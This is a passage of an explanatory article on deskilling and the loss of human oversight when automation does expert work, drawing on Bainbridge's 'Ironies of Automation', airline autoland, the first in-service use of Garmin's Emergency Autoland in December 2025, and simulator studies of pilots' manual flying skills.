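# Deskilling and loss of human control when AI does expert tasks that few people can do

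## What is the worry about machines doing work that few people can do?

Deskilling happens when a person or an organisation loses a skill because a machine now does the work. Psychologists and engineers were writing about it in the early 1980s, as computers took over the running of chemical plants and much of the work of flying aircraft. The spread of artificial intelligence into medicine, software and office work has renewed interest in the subject. The concern is mostly practical. Machines break down and make mistakes, and the usual plan is for a person to step in, which works only if someone still has the skill to do the work.

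Autoland is an autopilot function that flies an airliner's final approach and touchdown. If a fault disconnects it a few hundred feet above the runway and the crew cannot climb away and try again, one of the pilots has to land the aircraft by hand straight away, with whatever skill that pilot has kept.

A diagnostic laboratory that looks for cancer cells in patients' blood, for example, may use a cell sorter, a machine that measures cells one by one and diverts the tumour cells into a separate container so that staff can count or analyse them. If the sorter breaks down, the samples wait until somebody can isolate the cells by hand. If it instead drifts slightly out of adjustment, the tubes still fill and the laboratory still sends out reports, but some of the tumour cells end up in the waste. The error will continue until somebody can recognise a bad separation.

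### The argument in steps

Both cases fit the same argument:

1. A machine does an expert task well, often better than most of the people who used to do it.
2. People therefore do the task by hand less often.
3. Those who had the skill lose some of it, and newcomers never acquire it.
4. Now and then the machine fails outright, or keeps running and makes errors.
5. By then too few people can take the task back, or notice that the machine is doing it badly.

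Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims, and each may hold for one task and fail for another. Step 5, the conclusion, also requires that skill fade faster than the organisation can retrain or hire, and that there be no other way to do the task or halt it safely. A laboratory that can send its samples to a neighbouring laboratory the next morning, for example, has less need for skilled staff of its own. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can say how many skilled people are "too few".

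Hardly anyone disputes step 4. The argument depends mostly on step 3, and the evidence for that step is suggestive but not conclusive. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, summarise research in which skills decayed with disuse, and decayed faster for mental and precision tasks than for physical ones. They also point to weaker unaided performance among airline pilots and among doctors who examine the bowel for growths, after both groups had routinely worked with automation. They judge that none of this isolates the mechanism. The doctors, for instance, may have had different patients or made less effort.

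Step 2 can look like negligence. Gan and Gan, one an economist and the other an AI safety researcher, built a model in which a perfectly careful organisation takes it anyway. The organisation uses both an automated checker and human staff to catch errors, and it pays for the staff to stay in practice. Write *K* for the amount of human skill, *G* for the precision of the checker, and *m* for the probability of missing an error while the checker is working. The result rests on one condition:

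∂²*m* / ∂*K* ∂*G* > 0

More skill lowers *m*, but under the condition it lowers *m* by less when the checker is more precise. An hour of practice then improves safety less on an ordinary day, so an organisation that weighs costs against errors pays for fewer hours. In the numerical illustration, an organisation with the least informative checker catches 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. An organisation with the most informative checker catches 99.3 per cent and 21.5 per cent.

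Gan and Gan chose the parameters behind these numbers, so the numbers show that the effect is possible but don't measure its size in any real workplace. The condition can also fail, because some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. In the model, the better checker lowers the total expected cost of errors and practice, even after counting the bad days. Anyone who objects to the outcome therefore has to argue that performance on the bad days matters in its own right, which is easy to argue for landing an aircraft but not for many office tasks.

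### The terms

Step 3 includes both deskilling, in which people lose a skill they once had, and never-skilling, in which newcomers never acquire it because the machine did the work they would have learned from. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the doctors Berzin and Topol with introducing the two terms together, along with "mis-skilling", the learning of bad habits from a machine's errors. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call the trainee's problem "upskilling inhibition", a term that also covers experienced people who miss the chance to learn something more advanced.

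"Deskilling" has an older use, which Natali and colleagues trace to Harry Braverman's 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. In that use, it means breaking up skilled labour into standard tasks that need less expertise. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman thought the basic version of the deskilling thesis was too simple.

Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of these harms, because a person who used to do well on an assessment now does worse. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier, higher score for comparison. But employers can see deskilling only if they test people with the machine switched off, and few do. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) is a comparison of medicine with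 aviation by clinicians and Lufthansa flight safety staff. They observe that benchmarking algorithms attracts much more interest than benchmarking clinicians, and that in routine practice doctors are not regularly benchmarked after they pass their specialty exams. Jacob Sherson, who directs a centre for hybrid intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM, for *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, that deskilling would be "visible only in hindsight".

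The research literature has the same gap. Natali and colleagues found 22 publications that dealt seriously with deskilling by AI in medicine. Six reported interviews about what people expected or feared, and the other 16 were reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

Step 5 also combines two things, takeover and oversight. Takeover is a person resuming a task by hand after the machine fails or somebody switches it off. A pilot may have seconds to do this, while a laboratory may have days. Oversight is checking a machine's work well enough to notice errors and correct or stop it. This definition is stricter than the usual one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, and stress that putting a person in that position does not make the oversight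 reliable. A technician who signs every report without being able to spot a bad one satisfies many written policies but does not provide oversight in the stricter sense.

### Doing, judging and deciding

When a machine takes over a task, people may lose the ability to do it, the ability to judge whether it is done well, or the power to decide whether the machine is used at all. These losses can occur separately, but writers on automation often treat them as one.

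Doing a task and judging whether it is being done properly are separate skills, and a person can have either without the other. A technician who could never isolate a tumour cell by hand can still check the sorter by feeding it a sample with a known number of tumour cells and counting what comes out. A pilot who flies very well by hand can still fail to notice that something needs doing. Ong and colleagues cite the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013, in which the crew relied on the automatic throttle to hold the aircraft's speed and did not realise that they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. However well or badly the pilots could fly by hand, the trouble began when they did not notice that the speed was falling.

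Still, people usually learn to judge a task by doing it, so those who stop doing it tend to get worse at judging it. Health Education England's *The risk of deskilling*, guidance for the National Health Service, suggests that staff might handle a proportion of cases manually, both to keep their skills and to provide current human results to compare with the AI's. For newcomers, the damage may come earlier. Cottingham (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reports that a researcher named Liu and his team propose that never-skilling includes a "calibration deficit", in which learners do not know when to trust a machine's output and when to check it. This hypothesis about how the harm arises still needs measurement.

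The power to decide differs from skill because it depends on authority as well as competence. The German Ethics Council's *Press release 02/2023* (2023) lists preserving options for human control and preventing the loss of important skills as separate recommendations. If an airline forbade its pilots to fly by hand on certain approaches, they would still have the skill but could no longer choose to use it there. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a category for this loss, which covers people handing key decisions to AI systems and the systems making decisions that reduce human control.

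More often, people keep their formal authority but cannot use it without stopping the work. A laboratory director may have every right to switch the sorter off but no way to process samples afterwards. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, describes organisations that remove a system and expect their old abilities to return. They may instead find that they are short of skilled staff, that knowledge nobody wrote down has gone, and that the remaining staff no longer trust their own decisions. In such a case, the loss of skill has caused the loss of control, even if the machine does not resist being switched off. A second machine or a contract with another laboratory would restore the director's choice without restoring anyone's skill, so the power to decide depends on having a fallback, whether or not that is a person.

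It is uncertain how far this reaches beyond single organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions the argument that weaker human decision-making could impair oversight of AI in critical sectors and make institutions less accountable. It calls such wider effects "highly speculative" and says there are no good methods yet for measuring them.

### Why a small pool makes it worse

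Every airline pilot learns to land by hand, and crews still make most landings that way, so aviation could lose many skilled people before it ran short. Other skills are rare even before machines take over the work. A laboratory may have only two or three specialists who can isolate a handful of tumour cells from millions of blood cells by hand.

Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs in reserve when training takes time. Suppose an organisation must always have a skill level of at least 1, loses 10 per cent of its skill in each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect. It then has to start with 1.372, because 1.372 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is almost exactly 1. Training that starts only when the machine fails would come too late to supply any of the extra 0.372.

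The reserve is the same in proportion for a large organisation and a small one, but the small one is more likely to lose all its skilled people by chance. Suppose each skilled person has a one-in-ten chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces those who leave. After five years, the probability that any one of them has left is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A group of thirty will have shrunk to about eighteen on average, and the chance that all thirty have left is almost zero. For a group of three, the chance that all have left is 0.41³, or about 7 per cent. The risk is probably higher in real groups, because colleagues of the same age tend to retire together.

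In a small field, the only people who can teach the work are those who can do it, so each departure removes both a worker and a trainer. The employer also cannot easily hire a replacement, because few other laboratories have anyone to spare. However, keeping three people in practice costs far less than keeping thousands in practice. A laboratory that saw the problem coming could probably afford to deal with it, so the more likely difficulty is that nobody notices in time.

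Some tasks, such as measuring thousands of cells a second, have never been possible for people. For these tasks, people have no skill to lose, and no one expects them to take over by hand. The remaining worry is whether anyone can tell when the machine has gone wrong.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made most of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, where control-room operators keep temperatures, flows and pressures within limits, and took some examples from flight decks. She began with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which is largely watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

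Bainbridge first considered the physical skills an operator needs to take over a process. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and it settles smoothly. An inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way, so the process swings around its target. She wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, starting with the sense of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore have become a beginner again. If the readings swing after he takes over, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last adjustment. Something is also already wrong when he takes over, so he needs more skill than he used to need on an average day.

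Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people seldom use it. Bainbridge asked her readers to think of any subject they had passed an exam in at school and had not thought about since. She added that this kind of working knowledge develops only through using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice will not replace it. Her most important conclusion for rare skills may be that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had built up through manual work before automation, which later generations could not be expected to have. In modern terms, the first generation faces deskilling and the next faces never-skilling, and an organisation may see no trouble until the first generation retires. Bainbridge presented this loss of skills between generations as a concern and offered no data for it.

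She also pointed out that even a fully practised expert who takes over from a machine in an emergency has to act on very little information. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time to do this. A poor takeover by itself is therefore weak evidence of deskilling.

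People also struggle to monitor machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 experiments as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called such monitoring "impossible", which is stronger than later research supports, but later studies have also found that people do it poorly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people's monitoring of rarely failing systems got worse the longer they watched. It also cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies requiring people to oversee algorithms,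 which concluded that people largely could not do what the policies required. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps by themselves, and argue that long use of these systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them.

Bainbridge's boldest claim is that a person has "an impossible task" when monitoring a computer that a company installed because human judgement was inadequate. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge in a general way whether the results look acceptable. That sense of what looks acceptable is a poor guide, because it relies on the same human judgement that the company found inadequate.

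That is true of checking each decision in real time, but not of all checking. A person can often test a result without being able to reproduce it, as the technician does with a sample of known content. The test requires time and something to compare the machine's output with. The laboratory can have both if it plans for them. A pilot a hundred feet above the runway has almost no time to check, even with instruments and a view through the windscreen for comparison.

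## How does an aircraft land itself, and how often do pilots let it?

Some airliners have been able to land themselves with passengers on board since the 1960s. Much of the early work took place in Britain, where winter fog could nearly close Heathrow for days at a time and pilots needed a way to land without seeing the runway. In *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, a July 2011 article in Airbus's safety magazine, Norden dates the first fully automatic landing of an airliner with passengers to January 1969.

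Autoland uses conventional control engineering and does not learn. Engineers decided in advance how the aircraft should respond to each error in its position or speed, and the computers apply those rules repeatedly during the approach, so the same readings always produce the same commands. Any effect autoland has had on pilots' skill therefore did not come from artificial intelligence in the modern sense.

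### From the radio beams to the runway

An airliner's autoland usually follows two radio beams, which together make up the instrument landing system. One beam, the localizer, comes from a transmitter beyond the far end of the runway and shows how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline. The other, the glideslope, comes from a transmitter beside the runway near the touchdown point. It rises at about three degrees and marks the correct height at each distance from the touchdown point.

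The autopilot turns the aircraft onto the localizer, usually flies level until it meets the glideslope from below, and then follows both beams down. If the aircraft drifts to the right, the computers bank it slightly to the left. If it sinks below the glideslope, they raise the nose. An automatic throttle holds the speed.

Errors matter more as an aircraft nears the ground because the autopilot has less room to correct them. On a three-degree path, an aircraft 300 feet up has about 6,000 feet to travel before it touches down, and one 100 feet up has about 2,000. A small sideways correction may take ten seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 180 knots covers about 3,000 feet. The autopilot therefore has room to make this correction if it starts at 300 feet, but not at 100.

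The glideslope cannot guide the end of the landing, because an aircraft that followed it all the way down would hit the runway too hard. The autopilot instead relies on a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. At roughly 50 feet the autopilot begins the flare, raising the nose and reducing thrust so that the aircraft settles onto the runway. In a crosswind the nose has been pointing partly into the wind, so the autopilot also has to line it up with the runway. After touchdown it keeps following the localizer, using the rudder to hold the centreline while the brakes slow the aircraft.

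A fault during the flare could push a control surface to its limit before a pilot had time to react. Designers therefore install several sets of computers and sensors, and the system compares their results continuously. If there are three sets and one disagrees with the other two, the system disconnects it and continues the landing. Some designs use two pairs instead. With only two single computers, the system can detect a disagreement but can't identify which computer is at fault, so the autopilot has to disconnect and leave the landing to the pilot.

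Engineers call a system "fail-operational" if it can finish the landing after one fault, and "fail-passive" if it disconnects without upsetting the aircraft's path. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification rule *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) lets a fail-passive system lose control of the landing at most once in a thousand approaches below the decision height. This is the point at which pilots must climb away unless they have the required view of the runway. For a fail-operational system, the chance of a total loss of the landing system close to the ground must be "extremely remote". It must still be able to disconnect safely if a second fault follows the first.

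### What the crew has to do

Before using autoland, the pilots check that the wind is within limits (about 23 knots of crosswind for the Airbus A340-500 when Norden wrote), that no earlier fault has reduced what the system can do, and that their airline has approved the runway for automatic landings. The slope of the runway and the altitude of the airfield can also rule out autoland. The pilots then set up the approach, lower the flaps and landing gear, and watch the autopilot's display to check that it is doing what it should at each stage.

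Pilots also have to watch for errors that start outside the aircraft. Other aircraft taxiing or taking off near the transmitters can distort the beams. Controllers keep traffic well clear in fog but often do not when visibility is good, so a crew that practises an automatic landing on a clear day may be following a worse signal than it would in fog.

Norden describes a crew who let the autopilot land their aircraft at New York's Kennedy airport. The crosswind was close to the limit, and the aircraft was flying too fast at 500 feet. When it was below 200 feet, another jet took off from the same runway, and the localizer signal shifted slightly. After touchdown the aircraft veered left and hit two runway edge lights. The pilots pressed the right rudder pedal and disconnected the autopilot three seconds after the wheels first touched. The only damage was scraped paint, but Norden advises pilots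 to disconnect the autopilot and steer by hand at the first sign of trouble, rather than press the pedals while it is still engaged.

A crew landing at Singapore did better. The localizer signal became unreliable at about 300 feet, and a red warning light came on at about 200 feet, roughly 16 seconds from touchdown at a typical approach speed. The pilots could already see the runway, so they disconnected the autopilot and landed by hand.

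In thick fog they could not have done that. Crews using a fail-operational system work with an "alert height" above the runway. Under the definition from DINACIA, Uruguay's civil aviation authority, the crew abandons the landing and climbs away if a duplicated part of the system or the relevant ground equipment fails above this height. Below it, the remaining computers complete the landing after a single fault. If they fail too, the pilots have to take over at once.

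When autoland fails in fog, pilots usually abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. EASA expects manufacturers to show that pilots can fly one by hand from any point down to touchdown without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength". Taking over is therefore easier than the blind landing by hand that many people imagine, but it still requires ordinary piloting skill. If that skill declined across the profession, a go-around that was easy enough when the aircraft entered service might become too hard for some pilots.

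### How rare automatic landings are

Airline pilots still land by hand on almost every flight, although many people think that airliners normally land themselves. In *Autopilot*, an undated article for the British pilots' union BALPA, Hammond puts automatic landings at fewer than 1 per cent of the total. Hammond gives no source, and a pilots' union has an interest in stressing what pilots do. However, the European Commission's *Few aeroplanes land automatically but new systems could make this the norm*, written to promote more automation, also reports estimates of about 1 per cent. The true share may be somewhat higher or lower, and it must vary between foggy and sunny places.

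Poor reliability is probably not the reason. Norden reports that one European airline judged only five of its 725 automatic landings over three years unsuccessful, none with serious consequences. One of the problems was a drop to a lower level of backup at 500 feet. Norden encouraged crews to use autoland more often, for example when they were tired after a night flight or had a low sun in their eyes.

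The main obstacles to automatic landing are on the ground. Heikki Deschacht, an engineer at the avionics company ScioTeq, says in the Commission's article that only 60 per cent of the airports that Airbus aircraft serve have an instrument landing system, and that not all of those systems are good enough for autoland. Controllers also have to leave bigger gaps between aircraft to protect the system's radio beams. During a long spell of fog at Heathrow in December 2006, this cut the airport's capacity from about 60 landings an hour to about 30. Hammond writes that an automatic landing is also, in many respects, more work for the pilots than a manual one.

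In some aircraft, a trained pilot can also land in fog without autoland, steering by hand in visibility that would otherwise be too poor. The pilot follows a head-up display, which projects guidance onto a glass screen in their line of sight. Alaska Airlines made the first such landing with passengers in dense fog in 1989. The computer still calculates where the aircraft should go, but the pilot keeps practising the landing.

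### What pilots practise and what they do not

Pilots land by hand but leave most of the rest of the flight to the autopilot. *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?* (Barry, 2018) used a year of flight recorder data, held by Cranfield University, from about 14,000 flights by one fleet of Airbus A319s, a short-haul airliner. The flights averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. On 95 per cent of them, the autopilot was off for less than 7 minutes 20 seconds. On nearly 80 per cent, the pilots flew by hand for only about four minutes, including time after take-off as well as before landing.

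The data come from one fleet, and other airlines may encourage more manual flying or less. The measure can also overstate how much pilots do themselves, because it counts all the time with the autopilot off, including time when the pilot may have been following steering cues from the computer while the automatic throttle held the speed. As the Asiana crash showed, a pilot can fly the aircraft by hand without controlling its speed.

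A few minutes of hand flying per flight gives short-haul pilots much more practice over a year than long-haul pilots. Suppose a short-haul pilot makes 500 flights a year, steers on half of them, and flies by hand for four minutes each time. That comes to about 17 hours a year, spread over 250 landings. A long-haul pilot who steers on only 20 flights a year would get 80 minutes at the same rate. Barry's sample provides no direct evidence about long-haul crews, but a few minutes per flight would matter most for them.

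Airline pilots therefore get regular practice at taking off and at flying the last few minutes before touchdown, mostly when they can see the runway. They get little practice at steering for long periods, flying by hand at cruising height, or working out where they are and where to go next without the navigation computer. Barry mentions the debate about whether manual skills are fading, and the counterargument that pilots who don't have to steer can keep a better watch on everything else. Only tests of the pilots themselves can show whether they practise enough, because flight recorders just measure how much they practise.

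Ordinary flights also don't teach pilots to take over from a failing autoland. If 1 per cent of landings are automatic, and every system fails near the ground at the highest rate EASA allows for a fail-passive one, once in a thousand approaches, a crew would lose the system at that point once in 100,000 landings. A pilot on board for 500 landings a year would see this happen once every 200 years on average. Disturbed beams, as at Singapore, make takeovers more common than this, but takeovers are still too rare to learn from. Pilots learn the task mostly in the simulator, where, according to Hammond, they practise automatic landings once a year.

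### The first emergency use of Garmin's Autoland

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells another kind of automatic landing system, Emergency Autoland, for small propeller aircraft and light jets. Many of these fly with one pilot, and the passengers can do little if that pilot collapses. The Air Current, an aviation news service, traces the system to the 1999 crash of a Learjet in South Dakota. The jet lost cabin pressure, its pilots stopped answering the radio, and it flew on for nearly four hours before it crashed, killing all six people on board.

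A passenger can start Emergency Autoland by pressing a button, and it starts by itself in some circumstances. The system chooses an airport by comparing runways and weather, flies there, broadcasts the aircraft's position and intentions, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. Two pilots were flying a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-propeller aircraft, out of Aspen, Colorado, with no passengers. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, described the incident in a statement quoted in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025). The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on their oxygen masks. Garmin's equipment detected the loss of pressure and automatically began an emergency descent. Autoland then engaged and set a course for Rocky Mountain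 Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

Along the way, a synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and gave the runway and the number of minutes to landing. Both pilots were in fact conscious. They could have switched the system off but chose to leave it on and watch it. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* gives the operator's reasons: the aircraft was in cloud and picking up ice over mountains, nobody knew why the pressure had failed, and the pilots could not take back one task, such as the radio, while Autoland did the flying. The Air Current describes a recording in which one of the pilots says that they can talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replies that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it.

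The aircraft landed safely at about 2:20 in the afternoon and flew again the next day.

Pilots have argued about the decision ever since. One reader who commented on *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, Ryan's report for the news site AVweb, thought the crew had given up their role too soon. By this reader's account, the system kept the unpressurised aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed a mountain range, although there was lower ground to the west. That is one person's reconstruction, and the operator maintains that the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong. The episode is poor evidence of deskilling because nobody knows how well these two pilots would have flown the approach by hand. It does show that competent pilots chose the automated system under pressure, more because of workload than because they were unable to fly.

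They were relying on a system that regulators had approved for a different purpose. Airline autoland is designed for normal operations with a working crew at suitably equipped airports, and it has two or three copies of the important parts. Garmin's system has to work at smaller airports and at a price that owners of small aircraft will pay. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that meeting the airliner standard of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would have made it too expensive for many of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA accepted a lower standard because they assumed that the pilot was already unable to fly. If the likely alternative is a fatal crash, even a moderately reliable system saves lives. That reasoning is not enough to justify using the system when two healthy pilots are on board and could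 land by hand.

The approved flight manual for the King Air limits Emergency Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator instead relied on a rule that lets a captain deviate from any regulation as far as an emergency requires.

The crew were also poorly prepared to oversee the system, however skilled they were. The Air Current reports that the manual only outlines how the system works and does not mention that it cannot go around. A pilot who did not know this might wait for it to abandon a bad approach. It is unclear whether any operator had trained its pilots to supervise the system. According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for a crash, even if nobody had given them the information they needed.

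The FAA opened an inquiry, and AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, had opened one too. Neither appeared to have published findings by early December 2026, so the public account of what happened in the cockpit still comes mainly from the operator's statement.

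The system has kept spreading. More than 1,700 aircraft already had it when King Air Magazine reported on the event. In September 2026 American and European regulators approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*), and the FAA approved it for another small aircraft, the Epic E1000 AX (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*).

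### Landing by camera, and flying with fewer pilots

Airline pilots have kept their landing practice partly because so many runways lack the radio beams that automatic landing usually needs. In a European project called IMBALS, Deschacht's team worked on a system that would let the autopilot land without equipment on the ground. It uses a camera on the aircraft to find the runway and calculates the aircraft's position from the picture. The early version needed a runway that the camera could see, and the team planned to add infrared for darkness and fog. The project was due to end in 2022, and Deschacht hoped the system would enter service later in the decade.

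Regulators are still preparing for such technology. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, as developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. If camera-based landing reaches airliners, it could affect pilots' skill more than sixty years of autoland have, because it would work in the clear weather and at the ordinary airports where pilots now get nearly all their practice. Airlines would have to decide how often to use it.

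Manufacturers have also proposed flying with fewer pilots. Under "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would be at the controls during the cruise of a long flight while the other slept. A later step would be a single pilot from take-off to landing. European rules currently require two pilots on any jet airliner. EASA commissioned research on both ideas and concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could adequately show that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. Its concerns included fatigue, the loss of cross-checking between pilots, and how anyone would know if the lone pilot fell ill.

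Much of the research dealt with how the second pilot would return to duty. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares the plan with the naps that European rules already allow in the cockpit, which last at most 45 minutes and are followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under the new plan, a pilot would be away for two hours or more. In simulator trials, crews who had to end the rest period early struggled to work as a team again, partly because the resting pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. The trials didn't find that grogginess made the crews perform worse, but earlier studies suggest that it can last up to 35 minutes. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the equipment meant to help with the handover, so part of the proposal remains untested.

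EASA now plans to develop better cockpit technology for two-pilot flights first, and to reconsider smaller crews only if that technology is proven there. Unions oppose smaller crews, and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has joined a campaign against them, according to its announcement *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

In the United States, the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended a practice, dating from 1984, of letting one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that normally require two. The agency cited safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemptions' conditions. A month later, the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to allow such flights, according to Daleo's *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (2026).

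Smaller crews would not necessarily mean less practice for each pilot. Fewer pilots would share each long flight, so each would land more often. They would lose almost no manual flying, because the plan for long flights requires the autopilot to be on while one pilot rests. The later step, to a single pilot, is the greater risk to skill, because new airline pilots now learn much of the job in the right-hand seat, beside a more experienced captain, and that seat would be empty.

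## Have airline pilots lost the ability to fly by hand?

Simulator tests suggest that airline pilots have mostly kept the ability to fly by hand. When researchers switched off the automation, nearly all the pilots they tested could still keep the aircraft under control. Some flew much less accurately than their colleagues, though, and many had trouble keeping track of where they were or working out which instrument was wrong. The main studies are small, and because none tested the same pilots before and after years of using automation, they are better evidence of how well pilots fly than of how much skill they have lost.

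### Steering and thinking in a Boeing 747

In an experiment reported in 1971, the psychologists Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still steer well but had lost much of their skill at the mental work, such as remembering procedures and picturing where the aircraft was. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in airline pilots, who fly regularly but leave most of the work to computers.

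Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours each, volunteered to fly a descent towards Memphis, a final approach and a go-around in a NASA simulator. For some of the hand flying they had an automatic throttle and a flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls to stay on the programmed route. For the rest they had only the basic instruments. Eleven of the 16 said that at work they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two said they ever practised with both off.

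The researchers counted an error when a pilot was more than 10 knots off the assigned speed or more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude, or let the course needle reach the end of its scale. The percentages below are shares of the assigned speeds, altitudes and courses.

| Error | Autopilot on | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent: wrong speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
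| Descent: wrong altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Final approach: off the localizer | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Final approach: off the glideslope | not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Final approach: wrong speed | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Go-around: off course | not tested | 6% | 13% |
| Go-around: wrong speed | not tested | 6% | 38% |

Only the difference in speed errors during the go-around was statistically significant. (The paper's text swaps the two conditions, but the counts and the odds ratio of 9 match the table.) The few pilots who strayed far from the beams on final approach noticed quickly and correctly abandoned the landing. Casner and colleagues concluded that steering skills were rusty but largely intact.

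The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which stores the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. They used radio beacons instead, which none of them still practised with. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how to work the equipment. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their charts and ended up at least two nautical miles off course. Three others were wrong by three miles or more about where they had to abandon the approach. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after giving up the landing. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then did not descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

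The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns the crew, then made three instruments fail. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their altitude. Only nine correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. In the last test, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen pilots worked out the problem, but 15 also slowed down enough to set off the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn that the aircraft is close to stalling. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

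During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the flight management computer was working, compared with 5 per cent when they had to navigate for themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who stop paying attention lose them. That is plausible, but some pilots may be less attentive in general.

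The contrast between steering and thinking is also less sharp than the paper's conclusion suggests. The pilots got the speed wrong 38 per cent of the time in a go-around on basic instruments, and the same percentage flew the wrong heading in the navigation test. With only 16 pilots, the figures are rough. If six of 16 make an error, the true rate among all such pilots could easily be anywhere from 15 to 65 per cent. The co-pilot in the simulator worked for the researchers and had instructions not to point out mistakes, so a real crew might have caught some of them.

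### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) used a larger sample and measured steering more finely. A European airline chose 126 of its pilots at random, which avoided the risk that only confident pilots would volunteer. In a test lasting about ten minutes, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind with cloud down to 270 feet, and the pilot had to follow the radio beams by hand.

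The pilots came from two fleets, the short-haul Airbus A320 and the long-haul A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the averages for each group in a second analysis of the same flights:

| Group | Pilots | Landings in past 30 days | Total flying hours | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
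| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

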